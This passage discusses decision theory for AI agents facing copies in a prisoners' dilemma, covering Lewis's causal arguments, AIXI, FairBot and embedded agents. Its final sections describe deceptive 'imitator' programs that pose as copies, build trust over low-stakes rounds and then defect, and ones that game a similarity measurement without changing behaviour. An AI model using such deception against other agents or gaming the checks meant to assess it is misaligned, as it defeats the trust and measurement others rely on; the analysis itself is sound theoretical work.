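Causal decision theorists accept that two copies will make the same move but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle, because each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Lewis favoured taking both boxes, and by the same reasoning a prisoner should defect even against a near-perfect replica.

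The four worlds that joint AIXI considered show why this view is persuasive. The opponent's move is fixed in each world, so defecting scores one point more than cooperating in every world the agent believes possible. Cooperation comes out ahead only because the agent weights the worlds differently for each action it considers. A causal theorist says that this mistakes evidence about which world the agent is in for control over which world it is in.

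The usual reply is that copies who reason this way get 1 point each, while copies who cooperate get 3. Lewis answered the same complaint about Newcomb's problem in *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (1981). He argued that the predictor has arranged to reward people who choose irrationally, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well. Likewise, a defector whose copy also defects could not have earned 3, because cooperating would have earned it 0 instead of 1.

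*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* holds that the causal method suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. On this view, an agent inside the universe doesn't intervene in it, because its deliberation is one of the processes the universe was going to contain anyway. Treating its choice as an intervention therefore discards useful evidence and makes predictions worse. This is a strong argument about forecasting, since a third party betting on what the copy will do should certainly use the agent's move as evidence. The causal theorist can accept that and still object that knowing what is probably true if the agent defects is different from knowing what its defection would cause.

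Both sides agree that a designer who is about to install one program in both machines should choose one that cooperates with its copy, since that choice causes both moves. They disagree only about what the program should do once it is running and can no longer affect the other machine. The designer's choice may matter more to someone who builds such agents, but a program that later recalculates by causal reasoning will not carry it out.

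### Imitators

An agent that cooperates because its opponent seems similar can be wrong about the similarity. Suppose some apparent copies are imitators that always defect. Since the agent needs only a probability above 1/3 that the moves will match in order to cooperate, it should keep cooperating until two thirds of its apparent copies are imitators. If half are imitators, it averages 1.5 points by cooperating and would average 1 by defecting.

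That tolerance also makes imitation advantageous. An imitator gets 4 points from every agent it deceives, while a true copy gets 3. If designers reproduce the programs that score best, the imitators' share will rise past two thirds and cooperation will collapse.

An imitator has less to gain in a repeated game. In the example with α, it could match the agent's moves until the agent was confident that their policies were identical, and then defect. But the first mismatch would refute that hypothesis, and the agent would defect in every later round. An imitator that understood this would do better to keep cooperating until the last round. Real copies could suffer too, because a single accidental defection would end their cooperation for good. If the agent's prior also allowed for imperfect similarity, the agent could resume cooperating after an accident, but an imitator would have more chances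 to exploit it.

The three routes expose the agent to such fraud to different degrees. FairBot is safe as long as the code it reads is the code its opponent runs. Players who rely on a similarity report have to trust the measurement, and an opponent can exploit them by learning to lower the reported difference without changing its behaviour. An embedded agent that can judge its opponent only by past moves has the weakest protection in a single important round, because a program can copy a long run of low-stakes moves and then defect when the stakes are high.
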